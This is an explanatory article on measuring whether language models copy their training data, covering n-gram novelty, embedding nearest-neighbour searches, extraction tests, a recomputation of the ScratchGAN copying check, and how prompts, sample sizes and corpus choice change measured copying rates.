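# Checking whether text generators copy their training data: nearest-neighbour tests with sentence embeddings and n-gram overlap

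## What copying means and what the test compares

Nearly all current text generators are language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) across a large body of text. That text, together with any data from later fine-tuning, is the training corpus. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this procedure prevents the model from producing a sentence, or a whole page, that appears word for word in the corpus.

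In a nearest-neighbour test for copying, the tester takes some of the generator's outputs, finds the closest training text to each one, and judges whether the two are too similar for the output to count as new. People run such tests for different reasons. A linguist may want to know whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways. A company may worry that its model will repeat private data or copyrighted prose. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that more than one hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of infringing copyright.

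### Why good samples are not enough

Reading a model's outputs cannot show whether it copied them, however good they are. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that copies a paragraph from its corpus. The paragraph will be highly coherent, but the model has only learned how to copy.

Human raters don't help detect copying, because they have not read the training corpus. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, note that a model which plagiarises its training sentences would pass any human check on quality despite being unable to generalise. One of their experiments, in which the task was to write the last sentence of a short story, comes close to this case. A neural model wrote its own endings, while a simple search program returned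 the most relevant ending from the training set. On a scale from 0 (human ratings perfectly separate the machine's sentences from real ones) to 1 (they cannot separate them at all), the neural model scored 0.15 and the search program 0.47.

Automatic quality scores also fail to detect copying. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) compared an image generator with a "generator" that only returned its training images. On the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality where higher is better, the real generator scored 6.49 and the training images scored 11.3. The same problem applies to text, because a metric that gives higher scores to text resembling human writing will score human writing highest, even when it is copied.

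So novelty needs its own measurement, separate from diversity, which is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. A model that copies a thousand different training sentences has diverse outputs but no novelty. Novelty is not good in itself, since random nonsense is extremely novel, as McCoy and colleagues observe. Some copying is also ordinary, such as repeating the title of a book. A finding of "no copying" is therefore useful only if the generator's sentences are already good.

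### Copying and memorisation

Copying and memorisation are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Copying means that an output reproduces training text in the same or nearly the same words, whereas memorisation means that the model holds information about particular training texts beyond what general skill at the language would give it.

Memorisation can be defined without reference to a model's outputs. In *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, van den Burg and Williams (2021) train a model with and without a given item in the training set, then take the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities assigned to that item. A difference of 10 means that the item is about 22,000 times as probable when the model has trained on it. On a generator of face images, they found no strong correlation between this score and a nearest-neighbour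 measure.

Retraining a large language model to test each sentence is impractical, and nobody can yet read memorised text directly from a model's weights. Lemley and Cooper therefore treat a model's outputs as evidence of what it has memorised. Their clearest case is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download). Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated the entire 304-page book near-verbatim, meaning in the same wording apart from small changes. The match was 99.2%, which chance cannot explain. When they tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, the model wrote fluent text that did not follow the book. It did name the hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so it had evidently memorised something about the novel or about web pages that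 discuss it.

In a single case, neither copying nor memorisation implies the other. A model can copy a passage it has not memorised because language is predictable and short runs of words recur. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced exactly the right next 10. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training corpus and about 1.8% of passages from articles that postdate its training, which it should not have been able to memorise. When the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the smaller figure came from a passage that turned out not to be new to the model. A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, while a fifty-token match is strong evidence.

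Even for longer matches, it isn't always obvious what counts as "in the corpus". In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete exactly, deleted those sequences from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates that the deletion missed, some shared shorter runs of tokens with other documents, and some were patterns, such as counting, that any competent model would continue correctly. After a stricter deletion that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

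Conversely, a model can memorise text that never appears in its output, because each attempt is so unlikely to produce it. If one attempt produces a passage with probability p, then n attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after roughly 3/p attempts. Cooper and colleagues found passages of books to which Llama 3.1 70B gave probabilities around 10⁻²¹. That is far above what comparable unseen prose receives, so the model has memorised them, yet sampling one would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, this is nearly seven times the age of the universe. They estimate that the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. In commercial products, filters may also block a copied passage before any user sees it.

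### The two measures of closeness

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Suppose a generator outputs the sentence "The minister resigned after the vote on Tuesday". It has eight words and so contains six 3-grams, or trigrams, from "the minister resigned" to "vote on Tuesday". If the only training sentence sharing any of them is "The minister resigned after the scandal", three of the six are absent from the corpus. The output's n-gram novelty, the share of its n-grams that are absent from the corpus, is then 50% for n = 3. Its longest match, the longest run that occurs word for word in the corpus, is the five words "the minister resigned after the".

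Suppose the corpus also contains "Following Tuesday's vote, the minister stepped down". This sentence means the same as the output but shares no trigram with it. To find it, the tester needs a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a separate trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but for illustration, let the output have the embedding (3, 4), the "stepped down" sentence (4, 3), and a training sentence about rain on the coast (4, −3).

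Cosine similarity compares two such lists. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up) and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. All three lists in the example have length 5. The output and the "stepped down" sentence get (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and the output and the rain sentence get (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.

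The nearest neighbour of an output is the training text most similar to it under a stated measure, and different measures can pick different texts. In the example, the nearest neighbour by shared trigrams is the sentence about the scandal, but by cosine similarity it may well be the one in which the minister steps down. For images, *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that shifting a picture by two pixels, which hardly changes it to the eye, can give it a different nearest neighbour when the measure is raw pixel distance. A model that stored slightly altered training pictures would pass a test based on that measure. Using both trigram overlap and cosine similarity on text guards against the same problem, and *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) used both for a small generator of news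 sentences.

Every output, however original, has a nearest neighbour in the training data, so finding one is not evidence of copying. The tester also has to check how close it is.

### Which way the search runs

The nearest-neighbour test starts from the model's outputs and searches the corpus for similar text. Most research on memorisation starts from the training text instead. An extraction test takes a chosen training text, usually gives the model its opening, and checks whether the model completes it. The *Harry Potter* experiment was an extraction test.

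Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, ran both tests on the same models, which shows what each direction misses. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents and sampled ten continuations of each. Only 1.0–2.2% of the continuations reproduced the document's next 50 tokens, and an extraction test would count no others. When they searched the whole corpus, they found that 9.0–13.6% of the continuations contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in it. Most of the copied text came from documents other than the one that supplied the prompt.

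The output-first direction has the opposite weakness, since it can only find copying in what the model happened to write. When the same models were prompted with everyday sentences, 0.4–0.9% of their outputs contained a 50-token run from the training data. They copied at least ten times as often when prompted with the opening of a training document. A sample with no copied text is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised its training data, and so is a failed extraction, because another prompt or more attempts might have succeeded.

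The tests also need different data. An extraction test needs only the text in question and good reason to think that the model trained on it. An output-first test needs the whole corpus in searchable form, and most developers do not release theirs. Barmina and colleagues note that this requirement "excludes most open-weight models"; they worked with three whose data is public, the largest corpus holding about six trillion tokens. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models with secret corpora, using text from the Internet as a stand-in. It found that 7–15% of what the models wrote consisted of existing strings of at least 50 characters. This method can err in both directions, because a match on the web does not prove that the model trained on that page, and the search misses copies from books that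 nobody put online.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the outputs. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of outputs before reading any of them, since picking out the nicest samples afterwards spoils the test.
2. Choose the corpus. This should be everything the model trained on, fine-tuning data included. If only part of it is available, or a substitute, every later number depends on that gap.
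3. Score by n-grams. For each output, compute the n-gram novelty at several values of n, and the longest match.
4. Score by embeddings. Run the outputs and the training texts through the same embedding model, and keep the few training texts with the highest cosine similarity to each output, along with the scores.
5. Put held-out text, human writing of the same kind that the model did not train on, through the same search. Its scores indicate how much overlap to expect from a writer who copied nothing.
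6. Read the closest pairs. A software licence and a paragraph from somebody's novel can have the same longest match, and it takes a reader to tell them apart.
7. Report both sets of scores beside the held-out ones, with the settings, the closest pairs themselves and the parts of the corpus that the search did not reach.

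## The test as run on a 2019 text generator

de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, called their generator of news sentences ScratchGAN. Its training corpus held about 300,000 sentences of at most 50 tokens each, so no more than 15 million tokens. The largest corpus that Barmina and colleagues searched is at least 400,000 times that size. With so little text, a tester can compare every sample with every training sentence. The team also printed some of the nearest neighbours next to their scores, so a reader can redo half of the arithmetic by hand.

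### Why people suspected text GANs of copying

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces samples, a discriminator learns to tell them from real training data, and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. A generator could fool the discriminator by reproducing the training data, so critics suspected that GANs with realistic outputs were copying.

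Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this and printed the nearest training image beside their generated images. By 2019 this practice was "somewhat standard" in image work, according to *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019). *A note on the evaluation of generative models* had already argued that it catches only the most obvious overfitting, and had suggested choosing neighbours with a measure closer to human perception and showing more than one of them. The ScratchGAN test does both.

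Text GANs were also hard to improve through small adjustments. An image generator can make a pixel slightly darker to better fool the discriminator, but a text generator picks whole words, which can't be changed slightly. Most developers got around this by pre-training the generator as an ordinary language model and adding a little adversarial training at the end, which contributed little. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tuned such models and found that one of their main scores was best when the adversarial phase barely changed the generator. Caccia and Larochelle (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, found that plain language models beat the GANs across the whole range of trade-offs between quality and diversity. A pre-trained text GAN can therefore copy its training data for the same reasons as any language model. Lee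 and Ha (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Embedding Space Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks for Text Synthesis*, report that earlier text GANs did reproduce training sentences, and they blame the pre-training.

ScratchGAN had no such pre-training, hence its name. Its generator never receives the training sentences. For each word it writes, it gets a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on how real the discriminator rates the sentence so far. The discriminator does receive the training sentences, and if it memorised them, it could reward the generator only for reproducing them exactly. Lee and Ha's argument that a GAN's generator is safe from memorisation because it learns without direct reference to the data therefore doesn't quite follow. The DeepMind team saw discriminators overfit quickly on a small dataset, and they trained ScratchGAN's with several standard safeguards, such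 as dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), but only a test could show whether these had worked.

The paper's quality scores could not show whether the model had copied its training data. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that a model that sampled at random from a stored training set would score perfectly on most of these measures.

*Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) uses n-gram overlap to test whether a model can produce sequences of real words, not whether it copies its training data. The test measured the share of 4-grams in 640 short generated strings that also occurred in a held-out test set. The best model reached 3.8%, against 0.4% for an earlier GAN. A higher score was better. Copying whole training sentences would have raised it, since real news prose shares more 4-grams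 with other news prose than misspelt output does.

### How the team ran the check

The check has two parts. In the first, the team took four random samples and listed the three closest training sentences to each under two measures, 24 pairs in all. In the second, they found the longest match in the training corpus for every sample in the full set and compared the results with those for other text.

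One of the two measures is a cosine over trigrams, meant to catch copied word sequences. Give each sentence a list with one entry for every possible trigram, holding the number of times that trigram occurs in the sentence. Nearly all entries are zero. If no trigram repeats within a sentence, the dot product of two lists is simply the number of trigrams the sentences share, and the cosine becomes

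cos = (shared trigrams) / √(trigrams in one × trigrams in the other)

An exact copy scores 1 and a pair with no trigram in common scores 0.

The other measure is the cosine between sentence embeddings, which is meant to detect sentences with similar meanings. The embeddings came from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe in a paper of the same name. It turns an English sentence into 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, plus a set of labelled sentence pairs.

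The caption of the published table calls both scores distances. They are similarities, so a higher score means a closer sentence.

### Recomputing the trigram scores

One of the four samples begins "A nice large part of Trump has to plan" and ends "in Florida, where he can be 100 percent away". The sample has 32 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and therefore 30 trigrams.

The sample's nearest neighbour by trigrams is a sentence about a man who did not pay taxes on his golf course. The two sentences share one run, "in Florida, where he", which is five tokens long and so contains three trigrams. The sample has 30 trigrams and the training sentence has 17, so the score is 3/√(30 × 17) = 0.13, as published. The next two neighbours share only this run with the sample, and they rank lower only because they are longer. They have 20 and 28 trigrams, which gives scores of 3/√(30 × 20) = 0.12 and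 3/√(30 × 28) = 0.10, also as published.

Another sample starts "I didn't know how to put him up to the floor". Its neighbours have trigram cosines of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.23, which can be reproduced only if the apostrophe is a separate token. "Didn't" is then three tokens, so the shared phrase "I didn't know how to" has seven tokens and five trigrams. The sample and two of its neighbours have 22 trigrams each, so those pairs score 5/22 = 0.23. If "didn't" were one token, they would score 3/20 = 0.15. A trigram cosine therefore means little unless the tester states how the text was split into tokens.

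The neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.25 is a longer sentence, with 39 trigrams, and it ranks first because it repeats itself. It contains "I didn't" twice and "'t know" twice, so three of the shared trigrams count double. This raises the dot product from 5 to 8. The neighbour's squared counts add up to 45, so the similarity is 8/√(22 × 45) = 0.25.

Splitting apostrophes this way gives the first two Florida neighbours 19 and 21 trigrams instead of 17 and 20, but their scores still round to 0.13 and 0.12. With these rules, the formula reproduces all twelve trigram scores in the table.

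The other two samples match on phrases just as ordinary. One is a garbled sentence about sport that shares ", and it's", or slightly more, with its neighbours. The other shares "people living in the" or "living in the EU" with its neighbours. The longest run shared by any of the twelve pairs is "I didn't know how to" (seven tokens), a phrase common enough to be written without copying.

The stronger claim in the table's caption is that the samples are not built from cut-and-paste snippets. A trigram cosine can't quite show that, because it divides by sentence length. Suppose the "I didn't know" sample had contained nine consecutive tokens from a 50-token training sentence. That pair would share 7 trigrams and score 7/√(22 × 48) = 0.22, just too low for the top three. The table would have shown the same three sentences as it does now, without the longer copied run.

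### The neighbours by embedding

The embedding scores for the Florida sample are much higher numbers, and they belong to different sentences.

| Measure | What the training sentence is about | Trigrams shared with the sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigram cosine | A man who did not pay taxes on his golf course | 3 | 0.13 |
| Trigram cosine | Trump's third straight day of campaigning in Florida | 3 | 0.12 |
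| Trigram cosine | A possible candidate for governor with a home in Miami | 3 | 0.10 |
| Embedding cosine | Donald Trump leading most national polls for the Republican nomination | 0 | 0.77 |
| Embedding cosine | Marco Rubio needing to cut into Ted Cruz's support in Iowa | 0 | 0.75 |
| Embedding cosine | Polls with Cruz ahead in Iowa and Trump ahead in New Hampshire | 0 | 0.72 |

The three sentences at the bottom have little in common with the sample beyond their topic, the 2016 race for the Republican nomination. None of them mentions Florida or Mike Pence, which the sample does, and the one about Rubio does not mention Trump. A reader comparing them with the sample would not think that the generator had reworded one of them. The same is true of the other samples. A sentence about reporters has neighbours in which people talk to the press, and a sentence about the EU has neighbours about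 migration, Norway and the referendum. No training sentence appears on both lists for any of the four samples.

Reading the pairs is informative, but the embedding scores add very little. The twelve scores range from 0.48 to 0.77, and the paper gives no score for uncopied news sentences to compare them with. A score of 0.77 would be low if ordinary held-out news sentences typically scored 0.8 against their nearest training neighbour, but high enough to call for a closer look if they typically scored 0.6. The trigram score of 0.13 is easier to interpret because it corresponds to one shared run of five tokens.

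The similarity scale is also partly a matter of choice. Cer and colleagues found that similarity based on the angle between two embeddings, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, worked better on average than the raw cosine. Both scales rank neighbours in the same order, but a cosine of 0.50 becomes 0.67 on the angular scale, while 0.77 becomes 0.78. A threshold from one paper can't be applied to another paper's scores without checking which scale each used.

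### The longest matches

The comparison over the full set of samples is the strongest part of the check. The team searched the training data for the longest matches to the ScratchGAN samples, to sentences from a conventionally trained language model, and to validation text (real news sentences from the same dataset that the model had not trained on).

ScratchGAN's samples shared a run of five or more tokens with the training corpus less often than real news sentences from the validation set or the language model's samples did, so on this measure its typical output shows no sign of copying. The longest match does not depend on the length of either sentence, so it catches copied snippets in long sentences that the trigram cosine can miss. The validation sentences also provide a baseline, which the embedding scores lack.

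The chart does not rule out rare copying. It plots the share of samples at each match length, on a vertical axis that runs up to 0.35. The team computed its other scores on this dataset from 10,000 samples. If the chart used the same number, ten sentences copied whole would be a share of only 0.001, which is too small to see. Printing the longest match in full would have let readers check for such copying.

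### What the results support

The team concluded that the generator was writing "genuinely novel sentences", though not always grammatical or coherent ones. The evidence supports this for the wording of typical samples.

But the grammar matters more than that concession suggests. Good prose naturally has long matches with a corpus of real news. A model that can't write coherent sentences will rarely produce five correct words in a row, so it will have few long matches whether or not it has learned anything beyond its training data. Early in training, the generator wrote strings such as "because kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings", which would pass any copying test. The finished model is far better, but it still wrote of a police officer who "would choose the honor of alcohol". Much of ScratchGAN's novelty probably comes from such errors, but we can't tell how much from the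 chart. One way to find out would be to keep only the samples that readers judge grammatical and compare their longest matches with those of the validation text.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. On validation sentences, the language model scored 42, ScratchGAN 154 and random guessing 5,725. The language model's samples had more of the longer matches, which is expected from the better model even if neither copied.

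A positive control, meaning a generator known to stitch its output together from training text, would have helped too. The team had already trained a suitable one, a 5-gram model, which picks each word based on the previous four and what followed them in the corpus. They used it to show that a standard n-gram quality score could be fooled, since it scored 20.67 against 20.73 for the training data itself, despite its very poor sentences. The chart leaves this model out, but putting its samples through the longest-match search would have shown how far a generator that reuses short runs differs from the validation text.

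None of this tests for memorisation. ScratchGAN computes a probability for each word, so comparing its perplexity on training and validation sentences would have been a fairly direct check. A model that has memorised its corpus will have much lower perplexity on the training sentences. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) reports this kind of check on a small image GAN, using estimated probabilities, and the training and test figures stayed nearly identical throughout training. The ScratchGAN paper gives perplexity for validation sentences only. It also measures the distance between the embeddings of the samples as a group and those of the training and validation sentences, but concludes from this only that ScratchGAN did better than the language model.

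NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2019, published three reviews and a meta-review explaining its decision, and none of them mentions the nearest-neighbour test. The meta-review praised the paper as honestly written. The reviewers' complaints were about quality. One asked why the paper showed so few samples from the finished model, which is also a fair question about the copying check, since its table covers only four. Another found the samples ungrammatical and incoherent compared with the language model's.

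That reviewer also suspected that the language model was a weak baseline, trained without proper regularisation (safeguards such as dropout). If so, the longest-match comparison with it is less reassuring, because a poorly regularised language model is more likely to repeat its training text, and almost any generator would seem original next to it. The comparison with validation text does not depend on the language model's training.

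## Choosing the outputs to test and the corpus to search

ScratchGAN generates text without a prompt and was trained on one small set of sentences, so its developers mainly had to choose how many samples to draw. Testing a large language model also requires choosing prompts, and that choice can change the measured rate of copying about fiftyfold.

### One test, five kinds of prompt

Barmina and colleagues used a test framework they call PropMe to compare five kinds of prompt on three models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from the Dynaword corpus, and one-third Common Pile. OLMo 3 32B is larger and was trained on Dolma 3, which has about six trillion tokens, mostly from the web. All three are base models, which continue text and have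 not been fine-tuned into chat assistants.

Each model wrote under five settings:

- **No prompt.** The model gets only the marker that opens a document.
- **One common word**, such as "The", which does little more than set the language.
- **An everyday sentence** from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers.
- **A sentence close to the training domains.** These come from sources the model did not train on, such as newer Wikipedia articles. The team kept the sentences whose embeddings were most similar to those of training documents.
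- **The opening of a training document**, 50 tokens long.

The team collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each model, corpus and setting. In the last three settings, they generated ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. The team then looked up every output in an index of the full training corpus.

An everyday sentence used as a prompt can happen to be in the training corpus, which would turn the test into an extraction test. The team therefore searched the corpus for the prompts too and discarded any it found. For Dolma 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 English sentences.

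The table gives the share of outputs that contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the corpus.

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the training domains | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
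| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

OLMo 3 produced long copied runs in 0.8% of its outputs when prompted with everyday sentences and in 41.4% when given no prompt, and both measurements are correct. It copied more than four times as often with no prompt as with the opening of a training document, even though people often treat extraction tests, which use such openings, as the worst case.

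### What the models copied

The researchers examined up to 100 matched outputs per model, corpus and setting, favouring the longest matches. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them into categories and the researchers checked its work. With no prompt, Comma mostly reproduced software licences, code and templated pages. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 outputs were code, much of it coding exercises. DFM Decoder wrote notices of sales, auctions and probate in the style of 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. When prompted with everyday sentences, models sometimes continued with Bible passages, and after a sentence from an academic article they could produce the licence notice that open-access journals print.

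Much of the matched text appears more than once in its corpus. The team counted how often the first 50 tokens of each long match appeared. Depending on the model and setting, the median count was 10 to 149 in Common Pile, 18 to 71 in Dolma 3, and 4 or 5 in Dynaword.

Repetition does not explain every match. With no prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs had a long match whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in Common Pile. With openings of training documents as prompts, 5.1% did. OLMo 3's results are harder to interpret because Dolma 3 often contains near-duplicate documents, so few long matches in any setting occur only once. Its rate of 41.4% falls to 30.0% if we count only runs with fewer than ten occurrences, and to 0.4% if we count only runs that occur once.

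Code matters more for OLMo 3, because 82% of its unprompted outputs looked like code. Without those outputs, 8.7% have a long match, not far above the 6.3% for openings of training documents under the same filter. Most of the fiftyfold gap therefore comes from what OLMo 3 writes about when unprompted. A later section discusses whether a reproduced licence should count as copying.

The study's authors state several limits. They tested only base models, and fine-tuning into a chat assistant could increase or decrease copying. Their prompts were controlled inputs, not a sample of what users type. For instance, they did not try a prompt that names a book and its author without quoting it. The search finds exact and near-verbatim matches but not paraphrases. They also did not calibrate the 50-token threshold on comparable text from outside the corpus. The closest check was a search for the prompts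 themselves, which found no match longer than 49 tokens. But the prompts average 11 to 15 tokens, so they could hardly have produced a 50-token match.

### Prompts closer to ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* used requests that people might really make to a chat model. Aerni, Rando and their colleagues wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing travel posts, tutorials, film reviews and recommendation letters, and gave them to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

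The 7–15% overlap with web text can't be compared with the PropMe table because it is a share of characters, not of outputs, and it counts matches as short as 50 characters. The table's 50-token threshold is 150 to 200 characters. Some of the 50-character strings are distinctive, but others are common phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

Overlap also depended heavily on the task, with explanatory writing producing three to ten times as much as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%, while half of the stories written for a Reddit forum contained no 50-character match at all. The published average gives each task equal weight, so a tester who included more tutorials and fewer stories would get a higher one. Instructions in the prompt also affected overlap. When the team told the models to write nothing that already exists on the Internet,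 the average for Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%, though some outputs across the models still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

To help interpret the overlap, the team asked for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation adds a good deal, but roughly half of the overlap appears even when the model can't have read about the event. The team also ran human writing through the same search. The median human story, explanation and film review had no overlap, while the models' medians reached 7.5%. The mean for human film reviews was over 7% because of plagiarism. The team checked 135 reviews that overlapped with the web for at least 80% of their length, and 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

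Real conversations are better evidence about ordinary use than invented prompts. Aerni and colleagues searched about 73,000 outputs from two public collections of chats and found similar rates, though for older models. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), from the copyright suits brought by the New York Times and other publishers, reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim matches, a rate of 0.00012%.

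That is one party's account. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, arguing that the company failed to preserve output logs. Even if the sample is sound, the expert searched only for the publishers' own articles, so the result estimates only how often ChatGPT repeats those articles. A search of everything the model trained on would presumably have found far more copying.

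The tester should choose outputs that match the claim being tested. To test a claim that a product rarely copies in use, the tester should sample real conversations at random. To test whether somebody could get training text out of the model, the tester should prompt it with the openings of training documents and also run it with no prompt. The results should go in separate rows, because the settings are too different for an average to describe any of them.

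### How many outputs to test

Suppose a tester draws n outputs at random and finds no copying. The 95% upper bound on the copying rate p is the value at which n clean outputs in a row would have a probability of only 5%, so

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four outputs, the bound is about 53%, so the four ScratchGAN samples printed beside their nearest neighbours are consistent with a generator that copies half of the time. For 10,000 outputs with no copying, the bound is 0.03%. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) presents this shortcut, known as the rule of three, as the classical approach to events missing from a sample.

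A tester can also use the formula to work out how many outputs to test. Claiming that the rate is below ε requires log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) clean outputs in a row, which is the stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026). That is 299 outputs for a rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

This many outputs are necessary because the most serious copying is rare. About 2.5% of the outputs that Aerni and colleagues collected contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. The longer matches included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. A sample of four outputs would have a 90% chance of including no match of at least 100 characters, and a sample of 10,000 would still have a 37% chance of including none of at least 1,000.

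The bound assumes that outputs are independent, but ten outputs from the same prompt are not. When Barmina and colleagues gave Comma the openings of training documents, 13.6% of outputs had a long match. If outputs were independent, about 77% of the prompts would have yielded at least one long match in ten attempts, but only 35.9% did. Some openings led to copying repeatedly. In the extreme case, where all ten outputs for a prompt agree, 10,000 outputs count as only 1,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. To account for this dependence, the team resampled whole prompts, each with all ten outputs, when computing confidence intervals.

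The same correction applies to another result in OpenAI's brief. Its expert prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 outputs and found no verbatim copying. Treating every output as independent gives a bound of 0.004%. But there were almost 100 outputs per article, so it is safer to count the 710 articles, which gives a bound of 0.4%. The expert also tried prompts designed to force copying from 19 articles, which produced 2.3% of the articles' content on average. The two results are compatible because a bound covers only the kind of prompt that produced the sample.

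It also covers only copies that the search is able to find, which depends on the corpus.

### Which text to search

A search of part of the training corpus can only undercount copied runs of words, because a run that is missing from that part may be present in the rest. Leaving texts out of an embedding search can likewise only lower the similarity of the nearest neighbour.

Searching only part of the corpus misses rare passages more often than repeated ones. If a tester searches a random fraction f of the documents and a passage appears in k documents in the corpus, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With a tenth of the corpus, the tester finds a passage that has 25 copies 93% of the time and a passage that has one copy 10% of the time. A search of this size will therefore find most of the licences but miss most of the novels, blog posts and private letters that appear only once,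 so finding no copying in a 10% sample is weak evidence that a generator hasn't copied someone's private letter.

Searching only the original training corpus would have missed most of the copying in DFM Decoder's unprompted outputs. The model was made by training Comma, which had already processed two trillion tokens, on another 30 billion, or 1.5% as many. Although this addition was small, the model wrote mostly Danish without a prompt. Of these outputs, 11% contained a long run from Dynaword, which was used in the later training, and 1.9% contained one from Common Pile, the original corpus.

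Chat models go through further stages of training, each with its own data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that finds verbatim matches for a model's answers while the user waits, can search the data from all of these stages because the developer of the OLMo models has released it. Barmina and colleagues left chat models out partly because they would have had to index this additional data.

Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web text, dating up to March 2022, in place of the secret corpora. They followed a method from earlier work on extracting training data from ChatGPT. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists the four public corpora in that earlier collection as The Pile, Dolma, RefinedWeb and RedPajama, which overlap heavily because they all draw on the same web crawls.

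A tester can estimate whether a stand-in corpus is large enough by counting how many copied passages smaller parts of it would have revealed. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes this check on its ChatGPT results. A 200-gigabyte part would have revealed just under 20% of the copied passages found with the whole collection. By extending the curve of passages found against corpus size, the researchers estimated that doubling the collection might add another 20%, and concluded that they had found most of the copied passages. This assumes that the missing text resembles the text already collected, so a curve fitted to web pages can't predict what adding a library of books or a licensed news archive would reveal.

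Aerni and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound because the models trained on newer and private text that the stand-in corpus lacks. But a match on the web can also be a coincidence, so it helps to describe matches carefully. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the public corpus SlimPajama in place of Llama 2's secret training corpus, describes its matches as continuations from the proxy corpus "rather than confirmed training examples".

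### What to remove before counting

Language models sometimes repeat one phrase or symbol until they reach the length limit. These loops can match a corpus for hundreds of tokens, because large corpora also contain pages of repeated symbols. Barmina and colleagues dropped outputs that both shrank to under a tenth of their size when compressed and consisted mostly of characters other than letters. This removed at most 75 of 10,000 outputs in any setting. They also ignored long matches that only repeated a unit such as "I'm sorry".

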